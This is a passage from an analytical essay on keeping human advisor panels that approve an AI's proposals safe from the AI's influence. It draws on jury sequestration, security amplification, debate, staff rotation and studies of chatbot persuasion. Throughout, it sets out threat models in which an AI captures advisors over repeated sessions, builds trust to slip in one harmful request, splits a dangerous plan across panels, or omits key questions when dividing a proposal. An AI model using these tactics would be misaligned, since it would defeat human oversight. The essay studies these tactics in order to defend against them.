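People may want a warning to prove wrong. If the oracle predicts that the oil will reach 80 kilometers of coast and the crews respond by containing it, the prediction was useful even though it didn't come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so people never have to lose a real answer.

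The oracle has no incentive to manipulate the reader, but it could still mislead someone by mistake. The incentive argument also requires that the oracle can't predict erasures. If it could predict that people would read an answer, every possible answer would earn zero and it would have no incentive to tell the truth. The argument concerns what training rewards, which may differ from what a trained system pursues. Uesato and colleagues raise the same question about their own agents, whose good behavior in training might not carry over to new situations.

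A more immediate limit is that the panel can only ask questions whose answers the automatic process can score without anyone reading them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if doctors still test the treatment when its answer is erased. To ask whether the bacterium will damage the coast, people would have to commit to releasing it whenever the system erased the answer, which is the risk they hoped to avoid. The panel could still safely ask how far the oil will spread without treatment.

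If an oracle predicts that people will replace its erased answer by asking another oracle the same question, it will forecast a world in which they have read the second answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again after an erasure. Five advisors who each asked their own oracle the same question would face a similar problem, and the system would probably need to erase all five answers together.

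### What courts learned from sequestering juries

Courts have used physical isolation for much longer. In the leading American case, *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that massive and pervasive publicity can by itself threaten a defendant's right to a fair trial (Flynn, 1993, *Prejudicial Publicity in Criminal Trials*). Courts respond by questioning potential jurors about bias, postponing or moving the trial, or sequestering the jury.

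Jeff Welty, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, explains in *Jury Sequestration* that fully sequestered jurors usually live together in a hotel for the length of the trial, while staff keep news and reporters away from them. Under partial sequestration, they sleep at home but stay together and isolated during the trial day. Both forms keep out news reports and strangers, but jurors still hear everything the lawyers and witnesses say in court, so sequestration doesn't protect them against a persuasive lawyer or a lying witness.

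Sequestering a jury is also expensive and unpleasant. Welty reports an estimated cost of $360,000 for the jury in the Casey Anthony murder trial and nearly $3 million for the O.J. Simpson jury, which revolted against the restrictions. Staff have to decide how to handle family emergencies and visits from spouses, and whether jurors may go jogging. The National Center for State Courts recommends sequestration only for the most serious cases and for the shortest possible time. Welty could not recall any sequestered jury in North Carolina.

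There is good evidence for the problem that sequestration is meant to solve. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt* combines 98 experimental results and finds that negative publicity makes people more likely to see a defendant as guilty, while favorable publicity has the opposite effect.

The evidence that sequestration solves this problem is much weaker. In 1995, New York began allowing judges to send deliberating jurors home for the night, except in trials for the most serious felonies. Lippman (1997), in *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials*, reports that the predicted increase in mistrials did not happen. The state saved more than $1.85 million, most of it on security. People whose family duties or religion had ruled out nights away from home could now serve, which made juries more representative.

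This suggests that routine overnight isolation added little, but mistrials are a poor measure of bias. A juror who read a slanted article at home and told no one would not have caused a mistrial. The change also excluded the most serious cases, which are likely to get the most publicity, and nobody was trying to reach these jurors as persistently as an AI might. A better test would compare the verdicts of sequestered and unsequestered juries that heard the same case.

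Sequestration also can't make jurors forget what they read before the trial, and publicity often begins months before a court chooses a jury. Jurors can then pass on what they have read. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* summarizes an experiment by Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy with 495 mock jurors in 96 juries. Some had read publicity against the defendant, some against the prosecution, and some neither. When they deliberated together, jurors who had read the publicity against the prosecution passed their bias on to jurors who had read nothing. After deliberation, jurors who had read the publicity against the defendant were not statistically significantly more likely to vote guilty than those who had read nothing. Ruva and Coy call for more research on when such bias spreads.

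A panel's sequestration therefore has to start before the AI has any reason to influence the advisors in advance. Keeping their names secret would help against personal contact but not against a campaign aimed at the general public. Designers could choose advisors who have had little contact with the AI, or replace those who have had too much. They could also screen candidates for beliefs that the AI has been spreading, as courts question potential jurors, although people may not remember where a belief came from.

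Partial sequestration would probably be enough for most decisions about irreversible actions. The advisors could spend a day or two in a building without phones or AI assistants, read the proposal separately, and vote before going home. This would be little trouble compared with a ruined coastline, but too much for the thousands of routine questions that a deferring AI might ask.

Isolation can also keep out information that would expose a bad proposal. Jurors don't investigate cases themselves, but they hear from lawyers on both sides. Advisors who read only the AI's proposal would hear from one side, so they need a way to send out questions and get evidence back, such as the results of a toxicity test in seawater, run by a laboratory that the AI doesn't control. The AI could then influence all five advisors through the people who carry those questions and choose the laboratory, so these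 people need the same protection from it.

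## Restricting and dividing what each advisor reads

Isolating an advisor does not protect them from manipulation in the AI's proposal, because they still have to read it. Designers could try to make the reading safer by splitting the proposal among advisors so that none of them reads enough to be persuaded, or by limiting the AI to explanations that the advisor might have written.

### Security amplification

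Christiano's *security amplification* aims to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Reliability amplification fails against an argument that persuades every member, so security amplification tries to prevent any member from seeing the whole of such an argument.

Christiano measures the difficulty of finding an attack by comparison with a harmless source of questions. Imagine a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random, by any method they like. If μ(Q) is the probability that they come up with question Q, then the complexity of Q is

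k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. The question "Is this water salty?" has low complexity because it might well come up. A three-page argument for one particular bacterium, tuned to win approval, has high complexity because it would almost never come up.

Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person. The group keeps dividing each question into simpler parts until the parts are too simple to divide. If every member sees only questions less complex than k_A, no member sees an attack that works, so an attack on the group must be more complex than k_A. Christiano hopes to repeat the process, building groups out of groups, until the simplest attack is too complex for anyone to find.

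The parts have to be simpler than the whole. Christiano's condition for this is that, half the time, the harmless source makes up a question and then picks one of the smaller questions that arise in answering it. A smaller question such as "Did this test use seawater?" could arise from many proposals. If each proposal divides into 16 parts, the smaller question has at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the proposals that lead to it. If 3,200 equally likely proposals lead to it, it is at least 100 times as likely as any one of them, which makes it about 6.6 bits simpler.

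The condition fails when a question reveals which proposal it came from. For example, the question "Is the following paragraph convincing?", followed by a copy of the AI's paragraph, arises from only one proposal, so an attack in that paragraph would still reach a reader. Christiano offers all this as a sketch and expects someone to find a better definition of complexity.

### One proposal in pieces

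Christiano's procedure for dividing questions, *meta-execution*, replaces most of the content with labels. An advisor sees a short message in which a label such as [evidence] stands for another message. She can open the label, pass it on unopened, or ask someone else a new question.

With the freshwater toxicity test from the earlier example, the division might go like this:

1. Ana sees "Should we approve [proposal]?" She asks for the proposal's evidence and its site, and gets back two labels, which she doesn't open.
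2. Ben sees her next question, "Does [evidence] show that the release is safe at [site]?" He asks Chen whether the conditions in the two match.
3. Chen asks two more people what kind of water each label refers to. One reads a line of the test report and answers "fresh water". The other reads a line of the site description and answers "seawater".
4. Chen tells Ben that the conditions differ, Ben tells Ana that the evidence doesn't show the release is safe, and Ana refuses.

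Nobody has read the AI's case for the release. A real proposal would take far more steps, and somebody would have to know which lines to look for.

Christiano tests the method against several hypothetical attacks. One is a phrase that makes any advisor who reads it fail. If each word goes to a different advisor, the attacker has to get some advisor to produce the whole phrase, and advisors can make that harder by randomly varying their wording.

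Another possible attack is an unreasonably compelling argument. Advisors would ask whether [conclusion] follows from [premises], and then whether that way of checking ought to convince anyone. They would not read the argument to see whether it convinced them. An argument that passed every such check would defeat the method, though Christiano isn't sure it would still count as an attack. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, but still found the basic approach plausible.

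### How small a question has to be

The scheme depends on the simplest questions being safe for a person to read. People can partly test this with a *red team*, a group whose job is to find attacks. Christiano estimates that one person trying a new question every 30 seconds would get through about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would get through two million. Christiano expects a deliberate search to find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random questions would, which makes those two million attempts equivalent to 20 million to two billion random questions. A red team could therefore plausibly check the 10⁸ questions that Christiano feels fairly safe relying on, but the same ten people would need at least 5 × 10²⁰ years to check the 10³⁰ that Christiano considers unsafe.

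William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, works out roughly how much a person could read within those limits:

| Type of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of gray | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

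Saunders calls this *low-bandwidth oversight*. The ten-word limit leaves little room for an attack to spread. Under *high-bandwidth oversight*, each person has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much as they can, so one corrupted person could pass the attack on to the others. A bigger group is more likely to contain such a person.

If an advisor can receive only a limited set of inputs, people could also write down the advisor's answer to every one in advance and use that list in place of the advisor. This would prevent manipulation through flattery or persistence, because a list's answers are fixed. But as Saunders points out, if you doubt that any number of such lists could do a task together, you should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

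Security amplification is part of Christiano's larger plan to train an AI to imitate a group of people who divide questions among themselves, and then to build larger groups out of that AI. In Saunders's summary, the plan is meant only to match the abilities of some known but unsafe learning method. Christiano does not claim that the resulting AI would never act catastrophically or never misunderstand its users. Even if the plan succeeded completely, it wouldn't supply the advisor that Kosoy's theorem requires, who never enters a trap.

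### Abilities that don't divide

Some human skills work only on whole inputs. Wei Dai gives the example of translators, whose knowledge of French may be accessible only when they see a French sentence, so a group whose members each see two words will translate badly. Christiano would divide the task anyway and accept the loss. After enough rounds, the group might know no French and only be able to suggest using a dictionary. It could consult outside translators, but to decide how much to rely on them, it would again have to weigh the benefits against the risks.

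In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argues that good judgment about safety may be lost in the same way. *Corrigibility* here means roughly being helpful to users while keeping them in control. It requires understanding what a request means, when it is ambiguous and what the user would object to, and people can't fully put that understanding into words. A group that sees only fragments would take requests too literally without noticing. Learning the skill from outside experts doesn't solve the problem, because the AI may corrupt experts who see large pieces, while those who see only small pieces can't use what they know.

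In his reply, Christiano distinguishes misunderstanding a user from resisting correction. Wei Dai had imagined an AI that, when asked to make some money, hacks into a bank without knowing that its user would object. Christiano calls this incompetence and expects a capable AI to avoid it. Hiding the hack so that the user couldn't intervene would be a failure of corrigibility. The small questions need to rule out only that second kind of failure, and the group can get better at understanding people as it grows.

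Saunders adds that researchers could spend a long time preparing people for a limited set of questions, so what an unprepared person would notice in 15 minutes is the wrong test. Wei Dai answers that people trained that thoroughly would be carrying out a program by hand, and asks why nobody just writes the program. Christiano thinks people can express much more than hand-written code can, even on small inputs. A program might also be far too slow to run, but an AI trained to approximate it could be fast enough.

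Saunders was unsure whether an advisor could read enough to be competent but little enough to be secure. Christiano's distinction matters less where there are traps, because a release caused by misunderstanding is as permanent as one caused by deception.

A group can go wrong even if every member behaves well. In Christiano's example, one member asks what the user wants and gets an approximate description. Another asks which action is best according to that description. Both questions look innocent, but together they lead the group to optimize for the description as if it were exact, and a user who wants to correct it becomes an obstacle. In the oil spill, Ben might honestly answer "What would clear the most oil?" and Chen might honestly answer "What could stop that plan?" The group would then have identified Ana's veto as a problem to solve. Christiano would rather the group ask what to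 do given that the description is only a best guess, but that requires members who can recognize when a harmless-looking question is dangerous.

### Experiments with divided questions

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people are harder to manipulate when each sees only a small part of a message. Two experiments tested whether dividing a question makes people more accurate, but their participants could see the whole question.

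In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide each question into about nine parts on average. The model answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model combined the answers. The comparison covers questions the model had been least confident about.

| Type of question | People unaided | With the question divided |
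|---|---|---|
| Long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Facts that take several searches | 45% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 0% | 18.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8.3% |
| Spotting deception by an AI (three sets) | 17% to 100% | 0% |

Each deception set contributed at most ten questions, so the exact percentages mean little. The failures occurred because nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, but GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, including weeds and how to keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, but the 14 parts dealt with spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

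GPT-5-mini had no instructions to hide anything. An AI that was trying to get a harmful proposal approved could leave out the decisive question on purpose, so people should either do the dividing themselves or check the AI's division. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) includes such a check in its theory of debate between AIs. People must be able to verify each step of the division easily, and a debater that proposes a faulty step loses at once.

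*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, required the AI to state the overall objective and explain how each part related to it. The study used 3,957 questions and 416 raters, and combined three raters' answers to each question. Accuracy was 64.5 percent with divided questions and 62.5 percent without help. But on questions the AI got wrong by itself, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. They also passed 15.1 percent of the detailed unsafe plans in one dataset, up from 10.3 percent.

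Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the differences. But a likely explanation is that the AI had already filled in most of the answers, 96 percent of them on one dataset, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work. Five advisors who all start from the AI's draft answers would have a new common cause of failure.

Combining the answers can also go wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some parts of a hard question still require judgments on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment is. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the parts may share the same uncertainty. If ten answers are each 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 35 percent if their errors are independent, but 90 percent if a single measurement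 makes them all right or all wrong. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which figure applies.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides the expertise instead of the text. Each specialist says only whether the answer lies in their own field, as when a cardiologist rules out heart disease without knowing the diagnosis. On four-option questions where a randomly chosen specialist has ruled out one option, an AI that avoids that option 90 percent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent. This measures an AI's average record, so it can't be used to decide whether to allow one particular release. The study used no human judges and simulated the specialists from known answers.

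### A panel that reads in parts

In a much milder version, five advisors could each read a fifth of the proposal. In the earlier example with a 5 percent common cause, a panel with a veto rule approved 5 percent of harmful releases, almost all because of messages that work on everyone. Suppose such a message works only on someone who reads all of it, and the flaw in the proposal is visible in just one part. Dividing the proposal then defeats the message, but only one advisor can see the flaw. The panel does better than before only if that advisor misses the flaw less than 5 percent of the time.

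Ten advisors, with two on each part, would catch more flaws. If each independently misses a flaw in their part 10 percent of the time, both miss it 1 percent of the time. But all ten would miss a flaw that shows up only when someone compares two parts, such as when one describes a freshwater test and another a stretch of sea. One or two advisors could read everything to catch such flaws, as long as their approval can't override anyone else's objection.

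### The diary and one-sided arguments

Kosoy's proposal requires the AI to keep a diary of reasoning in the advisor's place, and restricts the content of the AI's text instead of its length. The AI may give only explanations that the advisor could have written. This should rule out a magic phrase, or any argument too strange or clever for the advisor to have thought of.

Kosoy admits that this isn't enough. The AI could write down every argument for a plan that the advisor could have come up with, and none of the arguments against it. Suppose Ana could think of six arguments for the release and six against. Each argument in favor doubles the odds, in her mind, that the release is safe, and each argument against halves them. All twelve together would leave the odds unchanged, but reading only the six favorable ones would multiply them by 64, even if every word were true and Ana could have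 written any of it herself.

Ana would rarely have written that entry. If each of the twelve arguments has an even chance of occurring to her, she would list exactly those six in one diary entry out of 4,096. Kosoy would like a softer version of the rule, which limits how far the AI's behavior can depart from the advisor's. If the AI could produce no entry more than ten times as often as Ana would, this one would turn up at most once in about 400 entries, though less one-sided entries would still get through.

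Kosoy also hopes to strengthen the diary with debate. A second AI rewarded for successfully arguing the opposite side has a reason to supply the six arguments the first one left out. This fits the finding that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI. But if both AIs may use only arguments that Ana could have thought of, neither can tell her about a danger that would never have occurred to her.

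Debate can also reduce how much a person has to check. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One debater might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then defend that with a claim about the angle between two lines. The debaters keep making simpler claims until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then looks at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily.

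By the formula in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, if a question divides into ten parts at each of six levels, checking everything at the bottom takes a million human judgments, while following one disputed claim down takes six steps and one judgment. If the dispute is about a picture, it ends in a pixel that anyone can check. But a dispute about whether the bacterium will die out over the winter may end in a question on which experts disagree, and whoever has to answer it is still open to persuasion.

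## Rotating advisors and using fresh evaluators

Dividing a proposal or adding a debate protects an advisor during a single decision, but an AI may consult the same person for months. Rotation shortens that contact, so its effects have less time to build up. Without rotation, Ana may start to trust the AI because its first fifty proposals were sound. The AI may learn that she skims appendices and is swayed by historical comparisons. Her views may also shift a little with each conversation, until she approves releases that would have alarmed her at the start.

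Rotating advisors does not protect against an argument that persuades people the first time they hear it. A new advisor will be just as easy to persuade as the previous one, or easier if the previous one had learned to recognize the argument.

### One advisor for ten sessions, or ten advisors

Suppose the AI has ten sessions to *capture* its advisor, meaning that the advisor approves whatever the AI proposes from then on. If capture is gradual, the chance might be 1 percent in an advisor's first session and rise by one point with each further session. An advisor who serves all ten sessions then has a 0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.90, or about 57 percent, chance of avoiding capture, so the AI has about a 43 percent chance of capturing her. If ten advisors serve one session each, the AI has about a 10 percent chance of capturing at least one of them.

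If one person in ten is captured in the first session and everyone else is immune, a single advisor has a 10 percent chance of being captured, however long she serves. With ten fresh advisors, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is captured. If one captured advisor is enough to release the bacterium, rotation makes its release more than six times as likely.

For harm that people can undo, the number of sessions with a captured advisor matters more. With gradual capture, rotation reduces the average from 1.9 sessions out of ten to 0.1. With instant capture, the average is one session with or without rotation, because rotation makes capture more likely but ends it sooner.

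Real people probably differ in both respects, which favors terms of medium length. Suppose 3 percent of people are captured at once and the rest follow the gradual pattern:

| Length of each advisor's term | Chance of at least one capture in ten sessions |
|---|---|
| One session | 33% |
| Two sessions | 26% |
| Five sessions | 31% |
| Ten sessions | 45% |

These percentages are invented, but designers could estimate real ones by slipping proposals known to be harmful into an advisor's work and checking whether approvals rise with time in the role. If approvals depended mostly on the person rather than on time in the role, screening candidates would help more than rotating advisors. An advisor who had resisted the AI for a year would then be worth keeping, at least against the kinds of attack she had already faced.

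### Replacing one member at a time

A panel can limit how long each advisor serves without changing everyone at once. Suppose a newcomer replaces the longest-serving of five advisors after every session. Each advisor then serves five sessions, and the panel always has one member in their first session, one in their second, and so on up to the fifth. The table assumes that this rotation is already running, that advisors are captured independently, and that the AI must capture a majority.

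| Arrangement over ten sessions | People needed | Gradual capture | One in ten captured at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advisor throughout | 1 | 43% | 10% |
| A new advisor every session | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| The same five throughout | 5 | 38% | 0.86% |
| Five, with one replaced after each session | 14 | under 2% | 4.5% |
| Five new advisors every session | 50 | 0.01% | 8.2% |

If capture is gradual, keeping the same five advisors is hardly better than keeping one, because by the tenth session the AI has had time to win over most of them. Staggered replacement removes most of that risk. It also protects better against instant capture than replacing the whole panel every session, and it needs 14 people instead of 50. If the AI must win over all five advisors, the staggered panel's risk is below 0.01 percent whether capture is gradual or instant.

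Sometimes the AI needs to capture only one advisor, for example when a shutdown requires a unanimous vote. If capture is instant, the chance that the AI ever meets a susceptible person is 41 percent with five people, 77 percent with 14 and over 99 percent with 50. Rotation exposes the AI to more people, which is one more reason to let a few members order a shutdown.

Rotation lets the AI wait for a favorable panel. If it knows that two advisors are easy to persuade, it can hold back a harmful proposal until both are serving. Drawing the panel by lot from a larger pool after the AI has submitted its proposal would prevent this.

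### Bribery and staff rotation

Governments rotate officials to prevent corruption of the ordinary kind. When the German federal government decided to do so in 1998, there was almost no evidence on whether it worked. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea with a game in which one player is a firm and the other an official:

1. The firm may offer the official up to 9 *talers*, the game's currency. Making an offer costs 2 talers.
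2. The official accepts or refuses. An accepted bribe is worth three times as much to the official as it cost the firm, but carries a 0.3 percent risk that both players lose all their earnings and leave the game.
3. The official picks an honest or a corrupt option. The honest one pays each of them 36 talers. The corrupt one pays the firm 56 and the official 30, and takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

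Abbink tested rotation with a bribery game between firms and officials, using instructions that never mentioned bribery. In an earlier experiment, 18 fixed pairs had played the game for 30 rounds. Abbink had another 54 people play it with a randomly chosen partner in every round. The average bribe fell from 2.93 to 1.65 talers, and officials chose the corrupt option in 14.3 percent of rounds, down from 43.3 percent. Firms offered less, and officials who received a bribe were less likely to return the favor.

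Later experiments mostly agree. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favors. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favors less often when they dealt with strangers.

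A bribe works because each side expects something from the other later, and rotation removes much of that expectation. An AI that offers an advisor favors over a long period would face the same obstacle. A persuasive argument doesn't depend on future favors, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether rotation protects against one. The players also didn't know whom they were facing, whereas every new advisor would know they were dealing with the same AI as their predecessors. The AI could therefore build a reputation for being helpful that survived any number of replacements.

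### Inspectors who stop looking closely

An advisor can also become less careful without anyone corrupting her. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) compared restaurant inspections in Florida and found that, after adjusting for inspectors' differing strictness, a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They attribute this mainly to closer attention on a first visit. In an earlier version, they also found that restaurants adapted to what their inspector cared about. An AI could similarly learn which faults Ana looks for and neglect the others, which a replacement with different habits would catch.

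Attention can fade much faster than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and asks permission before running commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

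The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care, and those who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. Still, nobody was trying to persuade them, and most missed the danger even when fresh. Limiting how many proposals an advisor reads in a day may therefore matter as much as limiting how many months she serves. Outside the test, Claude Code users approved 97 percent of single permission requests but rejected 39 percent of its plans, so asking advisors fewer, larger questions may keep them more alert.

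### What companies learned from changing auditors

Auditors often spend many years checking the accounts of companies that pay them. European regulators call the resulting risk the "familiarity threat". European Union law limits how long an auditor may serve the same company because of this threat, according to *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), guidelines from the committee of European audit regulators (CEAOB).

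The United States requires audit partners, rather than audit firms, to rotate. As Lennox explains in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires an audit's lead partner and reviewing partner to change at least every five years. The act also ordered a study of rotating whole firms, and in 2003 the General Accounting Office concluded that doing so might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given its cost and the knowledge lost with each departing firm.

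*Mandatory Audit Rotation*, a comparison across countries, found evidence for both the benefit and the cost. After countries adopted rotation rules, companies manipulated their reported earnings less and recognized losses sooner, though other reforms at about the same time may explain some of this improvement. But audit quality was lower in both the year before and the year after each change of auditor. The new auditor's unfamiliarity with the company can explain only the lower quality after the change. Perhaps departing auditors put in less effort, which would be a reason not to tell advisors exactly when their term will end.

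In *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, Federsel (2024) studied the main risks that European auditors describe in their reports and found support for rotating firms. In the United States, by contrast, audit quality doesn't appear to decline on average during a partner's five-year term. New partners spend more hours on the work, but there is little sign that they improve audit quality. This suggests that rotating partners within five years may prevent little harm from familiarity.

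Lost expertise is probably a bigger problem when a panel replaces all its members at once than when it replaces one at a time, since four experienced colleagues can help the newcomer. But they can also pass on beliefs the AI has taught them, so a secret first vote is especially useful when a newcomer joins.

### Influence over weeks of conversation

How often advisors should rotate depends on how the AI's influence on them grows with contact. Researchers have begun to measure this in experiments with chatbots, but controlled studies typically last only weeks (*Long-term Measurements*, 2026).

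In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no prior information about the user for the rest. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with every session, rated it as more competent, and became more willing to take its advice.

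Closeness and perceived competence grew about equally fast whether or not the chatbot remembered anything. The two groups with personalized chatbots were less willing to take advice after the first session, but the group with questionnaire profiles caught up over the week. Memory had its clearest effect on how much people revealed. The number of personal details they shared rose by about 0.25 per session with a chatbot that remembered them, compared with 0.16 with one that did not.

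An easier alternative to rotation is to keep the advisors and erase the AI's records of them. This would stop the AI from studying Ana, but she would still remember fifty pleasant sessions, and in this experiment the human side of the relationship grew without any help from the chatbot's memory. Rotation addresses both problems. However, nobody in the study was trying to win approval for anything harmful, and an AI that was might make better use of what it remembered.

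A longer experiment found that some effects appear only after repeated contact. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 talked to it only once. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder towards the user. After a month, people who had used the warmer versions were more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious than people who had used the colder ones, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

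That is a small example of the drift that rotation is meant to prevent, since it concerns AI in general and not just the chatbot people were using. Their sadness at the end of conversations also grew by about two points a week, but their sense that the chatbot understood them fell by nearly as much. About 45 percent came to like the chatbot more and miss it more, 18 percent came to like it less and miss it less, and 23 percent missed it more while liking it less. Because individuals differ this much, a fixed term will be too long for some advisors and needlessly short for others.

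Greater trust in an AI does not necessarily make the AI more persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 3,160 Americans used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, and their trust in it rose slightly. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. By the end, their views had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

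Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up in persuasion. The effect was weak partly because the chatbot had an opening to make its case in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people never heard its arguments. An AI that regularly writes proposals would have far more chances. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often as those with few openings, and they were no more persuaded. The gradual model, in which risk rises steadily, looks too pessimistic for this kind of light, covert persuasion. A single conversation with open persuasion had a much larger effect, which is closer to the case where rotation can't help.

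Some effects also wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders and found that AI's influence on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 points at a later follow-up. In a side experiment during the stealth study, participants who discussed social media with a chatbot that favored it kept about 60 percent of the resulting change for at least three weeks. Advisors might therefore be able to return after a break, which would make a small pool of experts last longer. A break would not undo decisions they had already made, and an AI that met them again could resume influencing them.

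Flattery may cause a different kind of drift. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,400 American adults had twelve conversations over three weeks with an AI that was sycophantic, challenging or neutral. If a sycophantic AI makes talking to colleagues feel more tiring, an advisor may prefer to settle her doubts with the AI, which would be a problem for a panel. Systems that remember users may flatter them more. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that giving a model a stored profile of the user often made it agree with that user more, though not for every model.

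People who use AI agents for work also supervise them less closely as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. This may be sensible, because the product has improved and users have learned what it does well. But it can be hard to tell whether an advisor trusts the AI for good reasons or because the AI has built up that trust over time to prepare for a single harmful request.

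None of these experiments compared one long-serving advisor with a series of new ones. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,080 conversations in which 770 Italians each argued with the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The dataset could show whether opinions shift more in later sessions than in earlier ones. To test rotation, researchers would need to send the AI a new person each week and measure how many harmful proposals the AI got approved in total.

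### What a new advisor doesn't know

The simplest drawback of rotation is that a panel replacing one member after each session must train a new advisor every time. Few people may know enough about marine bacteria to serve. If accepting less qualified newcomers raised each advisor's rate of chance errors from 10 to 15 percent, a five-member panel deciding by majority would approve 2.7 percent of harmful releases instead of 0.86 percent.

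New advisors also may not know what their predecessors learned. If Ana once caught the AI passing off a freshwater test as proof of safety at sea, the AI can try again after she leaves. The AI can also spread a plan over several terms, so that one panel approves a larger tank, the next approves moving the tank to the harbor, and a third approves a valve that opens automatically when the pressure rises. An advisor who had seen all three requests might question the purpose of the valve.

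Some problems with rotation are easy to prevent. A refusal should bind later panels unless there is new evidence, because otherwise the AI can try the same proposal on each new panel. One or two people who never deal with the AI could keep a record of past proposals and look for patterns.

Handover notes preserve knowledge, but they can also carry the AI's influence from one advisor to the next. If the AI has captured Ana, she may write in her notes that its toxicity figures are reliable and that Ben's objections are a waste of time. Suppose that, in the gradual model with ten advisors, a captured advisor's notes cause the next advisor to be captured nine times out of ten. The chance that the AI captures anyone stays at about 10 percent, but the average number of sessions with a captured advisor rises from 0.1 to 0.4, which is still much lower than the 1.9 expected with one advisor throughout.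 In a panel, though, several newcomers may read the same notes, which gives them a new common cause of failure.

Notes are more dangerous if the AI helps write them, and a busy advisor might well ask it to. In the eight-week persuasion experiment, the researchers asked participants who already used an AI to have it write a "handoff document" that would pass their preferences and instructions to the new chatbot. If an AI wrote a similar document about a panel, its description of the advisors could remain after they had rotated off and its memory had been deleted.

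A safer handover would record only what the AI proposed, how each advisor voted, and which of the AI's claims later turned out to be false. Advisors could write their entries before each vote, when they have less reason to defend the result. If a newcomer judged the first proposal before reading the notes, the panel would also have one opinion that the notes had not influenced.

Rotation may give the AI a wider range of people to practice on, with each new advisor teaching it something about people in general that it can use on the next. The gradual model assumed that the AI's chance of success rises only because it gets to know one person. If the whole increase came instead from practice that works equally well on the next person, ten fresh advisors would give it the same 43 percent chance as a single advisor. If half of the increase carried over, the chance would be 28 percent.

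Designers could limit this by deleting the AI's records after each session and by not training it on the panel's approvals. The second measure is harder to accept because a deferring or imitating design learns from those approvals. An AI that never learned from its advisors would also have to keep asking them the same questions, which would use up fresh advisors faster.
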